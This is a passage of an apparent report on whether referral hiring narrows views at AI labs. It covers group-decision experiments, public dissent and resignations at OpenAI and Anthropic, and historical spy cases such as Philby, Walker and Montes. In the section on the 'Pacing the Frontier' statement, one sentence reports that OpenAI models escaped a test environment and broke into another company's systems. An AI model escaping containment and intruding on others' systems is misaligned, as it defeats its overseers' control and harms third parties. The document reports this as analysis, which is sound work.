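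The board members had less reason than the students to look for missing facts, because nobody told them explicitly that their information differed. They also had only 15 minutes to decide, whereas the students had no fixed limit. These conditions may explain the difference, but many meetings at work are also rushed, and participants may not realise that a colleague knows something they don't.

Groups of board members were fairly confident in their choices, averaging about 5 out of 7, and those that chose wrongly were as confident as those that chose correctly. A majority preference at the start made groups more confident and satisfied. A safety team at a lab could likewise take quick, friendly agreement as evidence of a sound decision.

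### Friends, strangers and newcomers

People who know each other may be better at sharing what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of friends, groups of strangers, and groups of two friends and a stranger to identify the culprit in a crime. The strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but the groups containing friends did better when members held different clues, because they pooled those clues while the strangers tended to combine conclusions they had already reached.

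This finding supports referral hiring, because colleagues at a lab usually have different information. It also fits the experiments in which members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, similarly found that members who felt safe taking risks with one another were more willing to ask for help and discuss mistakes. But people can feel safe with colleagues who aren't friends, and may avoid disagreeing with a friend to protect the friendship.

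Other experiments suggest that outsiders can improve a group's decisions. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) gave members of fraternities and sororities (American student societies) a group problem to solve. About five minutes into each discussion, a newcomer joined from either the same society or a rival one.

Groups joined by someone from a rival society were more likely to find the right answer, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009). They also felt they had worked together less well and were less confident in their performance. The groups did better because existing members who agreed with the newcomer felt awkward about siding against their friends, so they explained their reasons more carefully, and the rest of the group also worked harder. The newcomers did not bring better information or ask tougher questions.

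Someone hired from a rival lab might have a similar effect, but a friend of the team probably would not. However, the experiment tested social distance rather than difference of opinion, and the outsider's novelty might wear off within weeks.

A later field experiment in schools found a smaller benefit from outsiders. Some teams received newcomers with the same educational background as the existing staff, some received newcomers with a different background, and some received nobody. Teams with either kind of newcomer reflected more on their work than teams with none. Staff judged the newcomers with a different background to be less competent and cooperative, although these newcomers performed just as well. A lab that hires outsiders may therefore need to make sure colleagues listen to them.

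Newcomers can also be more persuasive than long-standing members. Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, tested psychology students in discussions with computer-controlled partners. A partner with a new perspective changed the majority's view more when it joined later than when it had been there from the start. At a lab, colleagues who had stopped listening to a familiar critic might consider the same objection from a recruit. But the students' partners were programs, so disagreeing with them put no working relationship at risk.

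### Sincere and appointed dissent

If everyone at a lab agrees, its managers could appoint a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the group whatever they really think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same case.

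Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people to think of more support for their own position, whereas a sincere dissenter led them to consider more possibilities. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, and varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether it matched the assigned position. The sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate.

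Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is only playing a role. She also said that a sincere challenge frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong, because a majority draws much of its power from being unanimous.

Appointed dissent may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which techniques such as devil's advocacy improved group decisions, though they note that the improvement may come from the structure these techniques give a discussion. Coffeng and colleagues tried a related method, asking some board members to each speak for one candidate, and gave others a sheet for listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Of the groups that used one of these procedures, 3 of 21 chose correctly, compared with 5 of 21 that used neither.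 Members who used a procedure nevertheless believed more strongly that they had weighed the pros and cons well.

A lab therefore can't count on procedures to replace the disagreement it loses through hiring. Employees who sincerely disagree seem more useful than colleagues assigned to disagree, as long as they feel able to speak.

### When like-minded people talk

People who lean the same way often hold more extreme views after discussing a subject together, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment with residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. When participants gave their opinions privately afterwards, the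 liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Views within the groups had also become more alike.

Part of the explanation may be that like-minded people each know different arguments for the same side. Suppose the three colleagues deciding on a release all know the same four reasons to delay and the same four to release, but each also knows one reason to delay that the others don't. Each starts out leaning slightly towards delay, with five reasons to delay and four to release. If they share everything, the count becomes seven to four, and they all favour delay more strongly.

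Their greater confidence is reasonable if their reasons are good and they haven't overlooked any opposing ones. But in a lab where almost everybody worries about AI, staff may know many arguments for caution and few against it, so discussion could make them too cautious. Discussion could likewise make a lab full of enthusiasts reckless. Schkade and colleagues asked about political questions with no agreed answer, so their experiment shows that opinions moved, but not that the new opinions were worse.

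### Diversity in working teams

If differences between members improve decisions, diverse teams should on average perform better. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich et al., 2024) combined results from 615 reports. Diversity in demographic traits, job-related background and ways of thinking each correlated positively with performance, but the average correlations were below 0.1, which means that diversity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in team performance. The relationship was somewhat more positive for complex or creative work, which would include much AI research.

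Averages this small make it unlikely that a lab could transform its decisions just by recruiting a more varied staff, but they do not rule out a large benefit in particular decisions. Most work does not depend on noticing one mistaken assumption, and on routine tasks the effort of coordinating people who think differently may cancel the gain. A diverse team that prevents one disaster in ten years may look ordinary in the other nine.

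Hidden-profile experiments probably exaggerate the usual value of disagreement, because researchers design the tasks so that group members' first choice is wrong. In ordinary work, colleagues often agree because they have good evidence, and further argument would waste time.

### From student groups to safety teams

Experience does not appear to prevent the failure to share information, since the board members did about as badly as students usually do. But they worked in random groups of three formed at professional meetings, not in established teams. Colleagues who have worked together for years may have learned whom to ask about what, and the success of the groups containing friends may be a sign of this advantage. Such colleagues may also have come to know the same things and make the same assumptions. Short experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

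Safety decisions also differ from laboratory tasks in that nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested whether groups overlook less information when they believe the evidence is sufficient to prove an answer. If they do, a team checking whether a known bug is fixed may share facts better than a team judging whether a new model is safe to release. The second team may be more inclined to settle for the majority's opinion.

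The experiments may also understate how strongly a leader's opinion discourages dissent at work, because the participants' careers do not depend on the leader. The findings on leadership seem more likely to apply to AI labs than the exact success rates, which come from a choice between imaginary candidates. However, nobody appears to have run such an experiment with an AI lab's staff.

NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings is closer to an AI lab's safety decisions. Esser and Lindoerfer examined 88 statements in the official report on the accident and found twice as many that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The proportion that fitted rose during the 24 hours before launch. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because researchers who apply a theory to a known disaster may find what they expect. Esser later found all of Janis's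 supposed causes of groupthink in the Challenger decision except similarity among the members, so the members of a group may not need to be alike for it to override its engineers.

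## Dissent at AI labs in the public record

Outsiders have to infer what AI lab staff believe from letters, resignations, public posts and political donations. None of this evidence separates referral hires from other staff. The public list of people who signed a 2026 letter gives their employers and some job titles, and US election filings name a donor's employer, but neither records how anyone was hired. So the public record can't show directly whether referrals narrow a lab's range of views, though it does give some evidence about other possible causes, such as pay, confidentiality terms and people's own choice of where to work.

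Most counts of dissent also lack a reliable denominator. If five safety researchers resign from a lab in a year, an outsider can't judge how common dissent is there without knowing how many worked there, how many usually leave, and how many of those who stayed agree with them. Publicity is a poor guide to how common dissent is, too. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, his post drew more than 100 million views, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

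### The letter nearly everyone signed

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and he got his job back. The share of staff who took part is clearer here than for almost any other event in the record, but employees could have had very different reasons for signing.

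Some signers were loyal to Altman and his colleagues. Voss (2023), an OpenAI employee, posted that she felt safe expressing herself to the company's leaders and chose to keep building with them. Someone replied that the value of her equity mattered too. Staff had money at stake, because the company had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that the crisis could have wrecked. Some may also have signed to conform, since each new signature made refusing more conspicuous. Even an employee with no opinion of Altman had a reason to sign once most colleagues had, because few people would want to stay at a company everyone else had left.

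Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter. He said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may only have wanted to keep the company together.

Staff were not asked about AI risk in the letter, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed about it. The letter also covers few of today's employees. By July 2026, more than 10,000 people on LinkedIn listed OpenAI as their employer. If that count is right, the 2023 workforce would make up about 7 per cent of the current one even if nobody had left.

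### Terms that kept leavers quiet

Until May 2024, the paperwork OpenAI staff signed on joining required them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose equity they had already earned. The release's non-disparagement terms banned them from criticising the company or mentioning the ban. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Silence from people who left before then is therefore not evidence that they were content.

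Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing the non-disparagement terms and expected to lose his equity. He told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI's risks. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, current employees were also holding back, and the non-disparagement terms only partly explain why.

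In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former lab employees published the letter "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after internal channels had failed. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones signed anonymously.

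Thirteen is a small number, but fear of the consequences could have kept it low. The dispute is good evidence that confidentiality terms concealed disagreement at OpenAI, although nobody can tell how much. The terms could also have affected hiring, since candidates who asked former employees about the company would have heard fewer complaints than those employees had.

### Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic

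Some people who disagreed with OpenAI's approach joined a competitor or started one. Anthropic began when two OpenAI executives left in 2020 over concerns that the company was putting commercial products ahead of safety, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Others from OpenAI joined them. These departures left OpenAI with fewer people who were worried about safety and gave Anthropic a founding staff who already knew each other and had similar views of AI's dangers.

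Jan Leike made a similar move in May 2024. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and told his former colleagues he was counting on them to change the culture, according to another Fortune article (2024). Within weeks he was at Anthropic doing what Lazzaro calls basically the same job. He is therefore unlikely to have moved for a different kind of work, which fits his explanation that OpenAI had neglected safety.

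John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He had worked with Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, and he left Anthropic within months. Moves like his are consistent with both self-selection and hiring through acquaintances. If worried researchers mostly befriend each other, those who choose a lab for its views will usually end up at the same lab as those who follow their friends.

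OpenAI meanwhile closed several of the teams where such people worked. It had promised the Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. It lost its AGI Readiness team that October and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. More senior people left or changed roles in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the company's heads of ethics and of safety systems among those who left. Such departures may reduce viewpoint diversity whatever the reason, but they count as dissent only if the person voiced disagreement.

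### An OpenAI employee's account

According to Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who posts online as leogao, few people worried about extinction work at the company because many of the most concerned refuse to join, and some who do join find it very stressful and leave. Gao said most of the worried people who have left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Gao knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, Leopold Aschenbrenner, and considered that case complicated.

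Gao also thought it was normal for most staff to have no strong beliefs about where their work was leading, because for most people a job is just a job. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and people who came from Google or Amazon brought those companies' cultures with them and gathered with former colleagues. If so, each team could have a narrow range of views even if the company as a whole had a wide one. A meeting about whether to release a model might include only one of these groups.

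Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI had, in effect, filtered out people with strong views on safety. A company selects against such people, even if it rejects none of them at interview, when its reputation deters them from applying and those already inside feel sidelined.

Gao and the critic largely agree about who joins and who leaves, but they differ over how far the company is responsible. The critic's case is stronger for departures than for applications, because managers decide which projects get staff and computing power, and Lazzaro reports that the Superalignment team never received the resources OpenAI had promised it. This does not prove that managers wanted worried people to leave, but a lab can lose a view without anyone intending it. In the invented lab described earlier, the minority's share fell from 30 to 14 per cent when its members left twice as often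 as their colleagues, whatever their reasons.

Gao's testimony gives only one person's impressions, and someone who worries about extinction probably knows the other worried staff best. It is still the most direct description of self-selection at a frontier lab, and Gao does not mention referrals as a cause.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the statement followed a security breach in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

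In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi quotes an estimate of how many people at each lab signed the letter. The estimate uses LinkedIn to count the staff.

| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These staff counts are rough. The following month, Fortune put Anthropic's staff at just over 2,500, which would raise the share who signed there to about 22 per cent. The Google signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, so the share within DeepMind may be lower than 1.9 per cent. Unless LinkedIn greatly overstates the size of OpenAI's workforce, Anthropic's staff were more likely to sign than OpenAI's, whichever count of Anthropic's staff is used.

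That difference could reflect greater concern at Anthropic, but it could also reflect the influence of its leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other co-founders signed the statement, and the company endorsed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist signed. Many of these employees were therefore agreeing with their leaders when they signed. Zvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. If so, the totals depend partly on whom they approached.

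Some staff were still reluctant to be identified. On a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. The anonymous signers included people at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both companies had backed the request.

Seventy of the signers left comments, which are more informative than the totals because they show disagreement within each lab. At Anthropic, Jeremy Hadfield did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". At OpenAI, David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, but Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google, worried that his company was making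 a catastrophe more likely.

People with such different views could sign the same text because its organisers left it vague. Zvi calls one of its phrases "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approves of the tactic. But the vagueness also makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how worried the signers are. It is even weaker evidence of the views of everyone else, who may have thought the statement too alarmist or too timid, or may never have seen it.

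### Resignations and warnings in autumn 2026

Coxon signed the July statement while at Anthropic and resigned in September. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

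He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. That makes his warning more credible than it would be from someone with shares to promote, although he still had equity in OpenAI. His case is also evidence that pay does not stop everyone from leaving. But we can't tell from it how many people stay for the pay, because the public record doesn't show who keeps quiet until their shares vest.

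Two of Anthropic's research leaders then publicly supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

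Both men evidently felt able to speak, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's staff must hide their fears. But their posts were only partly dissent. Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes such dangers seriously, so an employee who says AI could kill everyone is repeating part of the company's reason for existing. A current employee publicly arguing that Anthropic should close, or that its leaders exaggerate the danger, would be more revealing.

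If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried than junior staff, referrals might spread concern through a lab. At the US financial company that Brown and colleagues studied, the referrer was far more often senior to the recruit than junior. But Marks was giving an impression, and junior staff may be less worried simply because more of them joined during the labs' rapid growth.

Public statements may also understate how worried senior people are. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, an outsider who relied on interviews would misjudge the range of views among senior people.

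By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. A few days later, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit as well in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

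If many lab employees took Bengio's advice and resigned in protest, the public would hear more dissent while the range of views inside the labs narrowed. Bengio might accept the narrower range of views, since the labs would also lose people who help them build more powerful models. A rising number of protest resignations is therefore not a sign that a lab has become more open to disagreement.

### Political donations

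Unlike an open letter, a political donation costs money and doesn't require asking colleagues to join. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. These figures come from Transformer's analysis of federal election filings, *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

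Transformer's average of about $12,500 per donor implies that roughly 70 Anthropic employees donated, under 3 per cent of a workforce of 2,500. The three largest donors gave about a third of the total. The filings contain mistakes, including one person listed as an OpenAI employee who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

Anthropic's employees gave most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, congressional candidates who had written state laws on AI safety. Their employer supported the same cause. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

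At OpenAI, a donation to Bores was much closer to dissent. The company's president, Greg Brockman, is a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that spent millions of dollars opposing him. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 directly, and one gave $200,000 to a separate group supporting him, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The risk of Brockman's disapproval did not deter these donors. They are too few to indicate what most of their colleagues think, and some may have supported Bores for reasons unrelated to AI. But their donations do show that employees can use high pay to fund disagreement, even though such pay can also discourage it.

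### The missing staff survey

An anonymous survey would avoid many of these problems, but no frontier lab appears to have published one on its staff's views on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a questionnaire on topics such as whistleblowing policies, but the institute sends it to companies, so the answers are official company responses.

Anthropic does survey employees about other things. In February 2026 it judged the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate research mainly by surveying 16 staff on what the model could do, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could also ask a larger sample of staff how dangerous they think the work is.

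In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10 per cent when the question mentioned humans losing control of advanced AI. If a lab put the same questions to its own staff, it could compare the spread of answers to see whether its staff held a narrower range of views than the field. Comparing averages would not be enough, because a lab where everyone answered 10 per cent would have the same average as one split evenly between 0 and 20.

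### Missing alarm and missing doubt

Coxon thought that views at his two employers were limited in different ways. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". TechSpot quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. If he is right, OpenAI has too few people who are alarmed about AI, and Anthropic has too few who doubt its reasons for joining the race.

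Some people at OpenAI are alarmed about AI risk, including some of its leaders. A few days before Coxon's resignation became news, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board that same week. He expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Any shortage of alarm is therefore more likely among ordinary staff than among leaders, which would fit both Gao's account and Marks's remark about seniority.

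It is harder to tell whether Anthropic lacks people who think the danger of AI is exaggerated, because such people have no reason to sign a letter about it or resign in protest. The culture interview may screen some of them out, and others may prefer to work elsewhere. Edwards-Appell's comment does suggest that some of Anthropic's staff come close to thinking that no company should build frontier AI.

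Many Anthropic employees justify the company's work by the belief that competitors would be less responsible. Someone who rejected that belief would have little reason to join and, like Coxon, might soon leave. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If nearly everyone at a lab accepts an assumption, they may never test it in meetings. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference found the right answer only 7 per cent of the time.

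Staff may also come to agree after they are hired. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a New York Times profile that many people had arrived sceptical of long-term dangers and grown concerned when they saw how capable the systems were. The forum post *Notable quotes* reproduces the passage. If his account is accurate, Anthropic did hire sceptics, many of whom were later persuaded.

Those recruits may have responded to evidence that outsiders could not see, or they may have adopted their colleagues' opinions. A lab could not distinguish these explanations by surveying only its own recruits, but comparing labs might help. If recruits are responding to the models themselves, those at labs with similarly capable models should become more worried at about the same rate. If they are adopting their colleagues' opinions, they should move towards whichever view is already common where they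 work.

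## Records of spies, fraudsters and other insiders

Records of past insiders can show how they got their access and whether people they knew helped them. A friend may get a spy hired, or may draw an honest employee into wrongdoing years after the employee joined.

### When insiders turn

In 2013 CPNI, the British agency that later became NPSA, published its *Insider Data Collection Study*, an analysis of more than 120 cases. In 76 per cent of them, the insider acted on their own initiative after joining. Only 6 per cent had taken the job to do harm. The remaining 18 per cent includes employees recruited by outsiders. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), an infographic that draws on the study, also emphasises employees who joined meaning no harm but later changed loyalties.

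If these figures are typical, a referral system that caught every infiltrator would prevent about 7 in every 120 cases. Those 7 might be among the worst, since a foreign state usually chooses carefully which organisation to infiltrate. But an honest friend would probably have vouched for most of the people in the study.

CPNI also found that financial gain was the main motive in 47 per cent of cases, and loyalty to friends, family or country in 14 per cent. The loyalty category is too broad to be much help here, because it includes both people who steal for a brother and people who spy for their country.

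The employer's conduct seems to matter too. In passages that NPSA quotes, the study describes disaffection in many cases, ranging from a desire for revenge to a loss of commitment, and attributes this to managers who left grievances unresolved. By contrast, Carnegie Mellon University found signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6 per cent of the malicious insiders in its collection, two-thirds of whom had sabotaged computer systems. Its cases come mainly from American criminal courts, where prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant was disgruntled.

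Most insiders in the Carnegie Mellon collection (683 of about 1,100) seem to have worked alone. Of the 238 who had an outside accomplice, 28 per cent also had one inside the organisation, compared with 8 per cent of those known to have had no outside help. This may be because an outsider who has recruited one employee asks for introductions to others, or because a theft that needs a buyer also needs more people to carry it out.

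### Friends and relatives who recruit spies

Better figures on personal ties come from the United States. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the US defence department, Herbig (2017) coded published information on 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. The table shows how 207 of them began offending.

| When the spying began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Recruited by a friend or relative |
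|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |

Friends recruited 22 of these people and relatives recruited 8, together about one in seven. Among those who were recruited, the share brought in by friends or relatives rose from 21 per cent in the earliest period to 41 per cent in the latest. This was mostly because foreign services recruited fewer Americans, although friends and relatives also recruited somewhat more.

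Spying is so rare that even one in seven implies a strong link between people who know each other. Suppose, generously, that each of the 209 had 50 close friends and relatives with access to secrets. Thirty recruits among those roughly 10,000 contacts would be about 1 in 350. Millions of Americans have held security clearances since 1947, so fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them are known to have spied. On these rough figures, a spy's close contact was dozens of times as likely as an average clearance holder to become a spy. The earlier example required only a fourfold increase for linked colleagues to be a greater joint danger than strangers.

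That estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. First, investigators who catch a spy look closely at the spy's friends and family, so they find a larger share of the guilty people in that group than elsewhere. Second, Herbig recorded who drew each person into espionage, not who helped them get their job. Many of the 30 may have been in their posts for years before a friend approached them.

The 209 are also a mixed group, including people who leaked documents to the press, such as Edward Snowden, and others who broke technology export rules. John Reece Roth, a physics professor, let graduate students from China and Iran work on an Air Force drone project although he had been warned that this was illegal. A court sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth resembles a researcher who is careless about secrecy more than a spy, and hiring for honesty or commitment to the work might not have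 excluded him.

### Philby and the Cambridge ring

Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, soon after he left Cambridge University. In 1940 he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, where he rose to lead the section that countered Soviet espionage. He had been active in left-wing politics as a student and had married an Austrian communist, both of which were clear warning signs.

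Support from two people outweighed those warnings. Guy Burgess, a friend from Cambridge and fellow Soviet agent who already worked for MI6, helped Philby get in. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer who was loyal to Britain, had known Philby's father in India. He said that he "knew his people" when asked about Philby. MI5, the domestic security service, checked its files and found nothing against Philby.

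Vivian's recommendation was sincere, but it contained no evidence about what Philby believed. Vivian knew the Philby family's social standing and treated it as a sign of loyalty. People at an AI lab could make a similar mistake by assuming they know a candidate because they know the candidate's housemates or others from the same fellowship.

The Cambridge spy ring grew through friendship. Kim Philby gave his Soviet controller the names of Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, Burgess brought in the art historian Anthony Blunt, and Blunt pointed out the student John Cairncross. By the middle of the Second World War they had between them worked in the Foreign Office, MI5, MI6 and the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. A shared belief in communism made them open to recruitment, but hundreds of other Cambridge students joined left-wing societies in those years and never spied.

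Philby's friendship with Burgess also exposed him. When Burgess and Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951, investigators suspected Philby at once, partly because Burgess had been living in his house in Washington. MI6 made him resign. But colleagues such as Nicholas Elliott, a close friend, insisted he was innocent, and the service later gave him work in Beirut. He escaped to Moscow in 1963.

### Walker's relatives and friend

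John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell secrets. He supplied keys for the Navy's coding machines, which let the Soviet Union read the Navy's messages. He did not get his job through a friend, and no friend led him into spying.

Walker needed accomplices because he would lose his access when he retired from the Navy in 1976. By then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman. He later brought in his brother Arthur, who took a job with a defence contractor at his urging, and his son Michael, a sailor on an aircraft carrier. He also approached his daughter Laura while she was in the Army, but she refused.

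Whitworth and Walker joined the Navy separately and met there, so a record of who recommended whom would not have linked them. Vetting Whitworth more thoroughly when he enlisted would not have helped either. His case suggests that an employer should also pay attention to friendships that form at work, and to former employees who stay close to people with access.

Walker's former wife, Barbara, had known about his spying for years before she told the FBI in 1984. She later said she would not have called if she had known their son was involved. The FBI therefore got its lead through a family member, but family ties also delayed her report and could easily have prevented it.

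The Walker spy ring led the US defence department to found the centre that keeps its espionage database, according to the preface of Herbig's study. Arthur and Michael Walker both began spying in the 1980s, so this one family presumably accounts for two of the three people in Herbig's data whom relatives recruited in that decade.

### Montes and Velázquez

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the US defence department. She befriended Marta Velázquez when both were graduate students at Johns Hopkins University. In 1984, while Montes worked at the Justice Department, Velázquez introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in New York. They travelled secretly to Cuba the following spring, and Montes joined the agency that September. Prosecutors allege that Velázquez also helped her get the job. They made the charges against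 Velázquez public in 2013, when she was living in Sweden.

The Montes case is the closest of the three to a harmful referral, because her friend recruited her as a spy before her employer hired her. She was an infiltrator, but her education and earlier government work were genuine, so checks on her identity and history would have found nothing false. She also passed a lie-detector test in 1994.

A test of greed would not have caught Montes either. She acted out of anger at American policy in Central America, and Cuba paid her little beyond expenses. A candidate like her could truthfully tell an interviewer at an AI lab that she would not mind the company's stock going to zero. Spying for little or no money is common among recent cases. In Herbig's study, 68 per cent of the Americans who began spying after 1989 received no payment. Money was a motive for only 28 per cent, compared with more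 than 40 per cent in each earlier period. Divided loyalties were the next most common motive, at 22 per cent.

Disloyalty does not always run through personal ties. Montes's brother and sister were loyal FBI employees who did not suspect her, and her sister helped uncover a different Cuban spy network in Florida. A colleague at the agency reported a suspicion about Montes in 1996, but the security officer who interviewed her found too little to act on. He considered her again four years later, after learning that the FBI was looking for a Cuban spy, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

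### Why colleagues excuse warning signs

Philby's friends defended him for years, and Montes's employer set aside an early warning. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) use cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and nuclear plants to explain failures like these. They think organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite are especially likely to assume that betrayal happens only elsewhere. Managers in diamond mining and gambling, by contrast, expect some employees to steal.

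A related error is the halo effect, in which people assume that a colleague they like must also be trustworthy. Beant Singh was Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's favourite bodyguard. In 1984, after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused, and Singh and a newer Sikh guard killed her that October.

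Bunn and Sagan treat her refusal as a mistake that overrode professional advice. But she had a serious reason to refuse, because she could not claim to lead a secular country while removing people from her house for their religion. The proposal would have stopped these two men by putting every Sikh guard under suspicion. An AI lab that kept staff with unpopular opinions away from sensitive work would be protecting itself in the same way, and it would also lose their objections.

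Colleagues sometimes notice danger but gain nothing by reporting it. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. His superiors at an earlier posting knew he would soon move and become another command's responsibility. Removing him would have been slow and awkward, and some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. All his formal evaluations were positive. Army staff use the phrase "packaged for export" for a poor performer who gets a good review so that another command will take them.

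The habit of praising difficult employees to get rid of them is a danger for any employer who relies on references. A manager who wants a difficult researcher to leave one AI lab has a reason to praise them to another. A current employee who recommends a friend has some reason to be candid, because they will have to work with the friend if the lab hires them.

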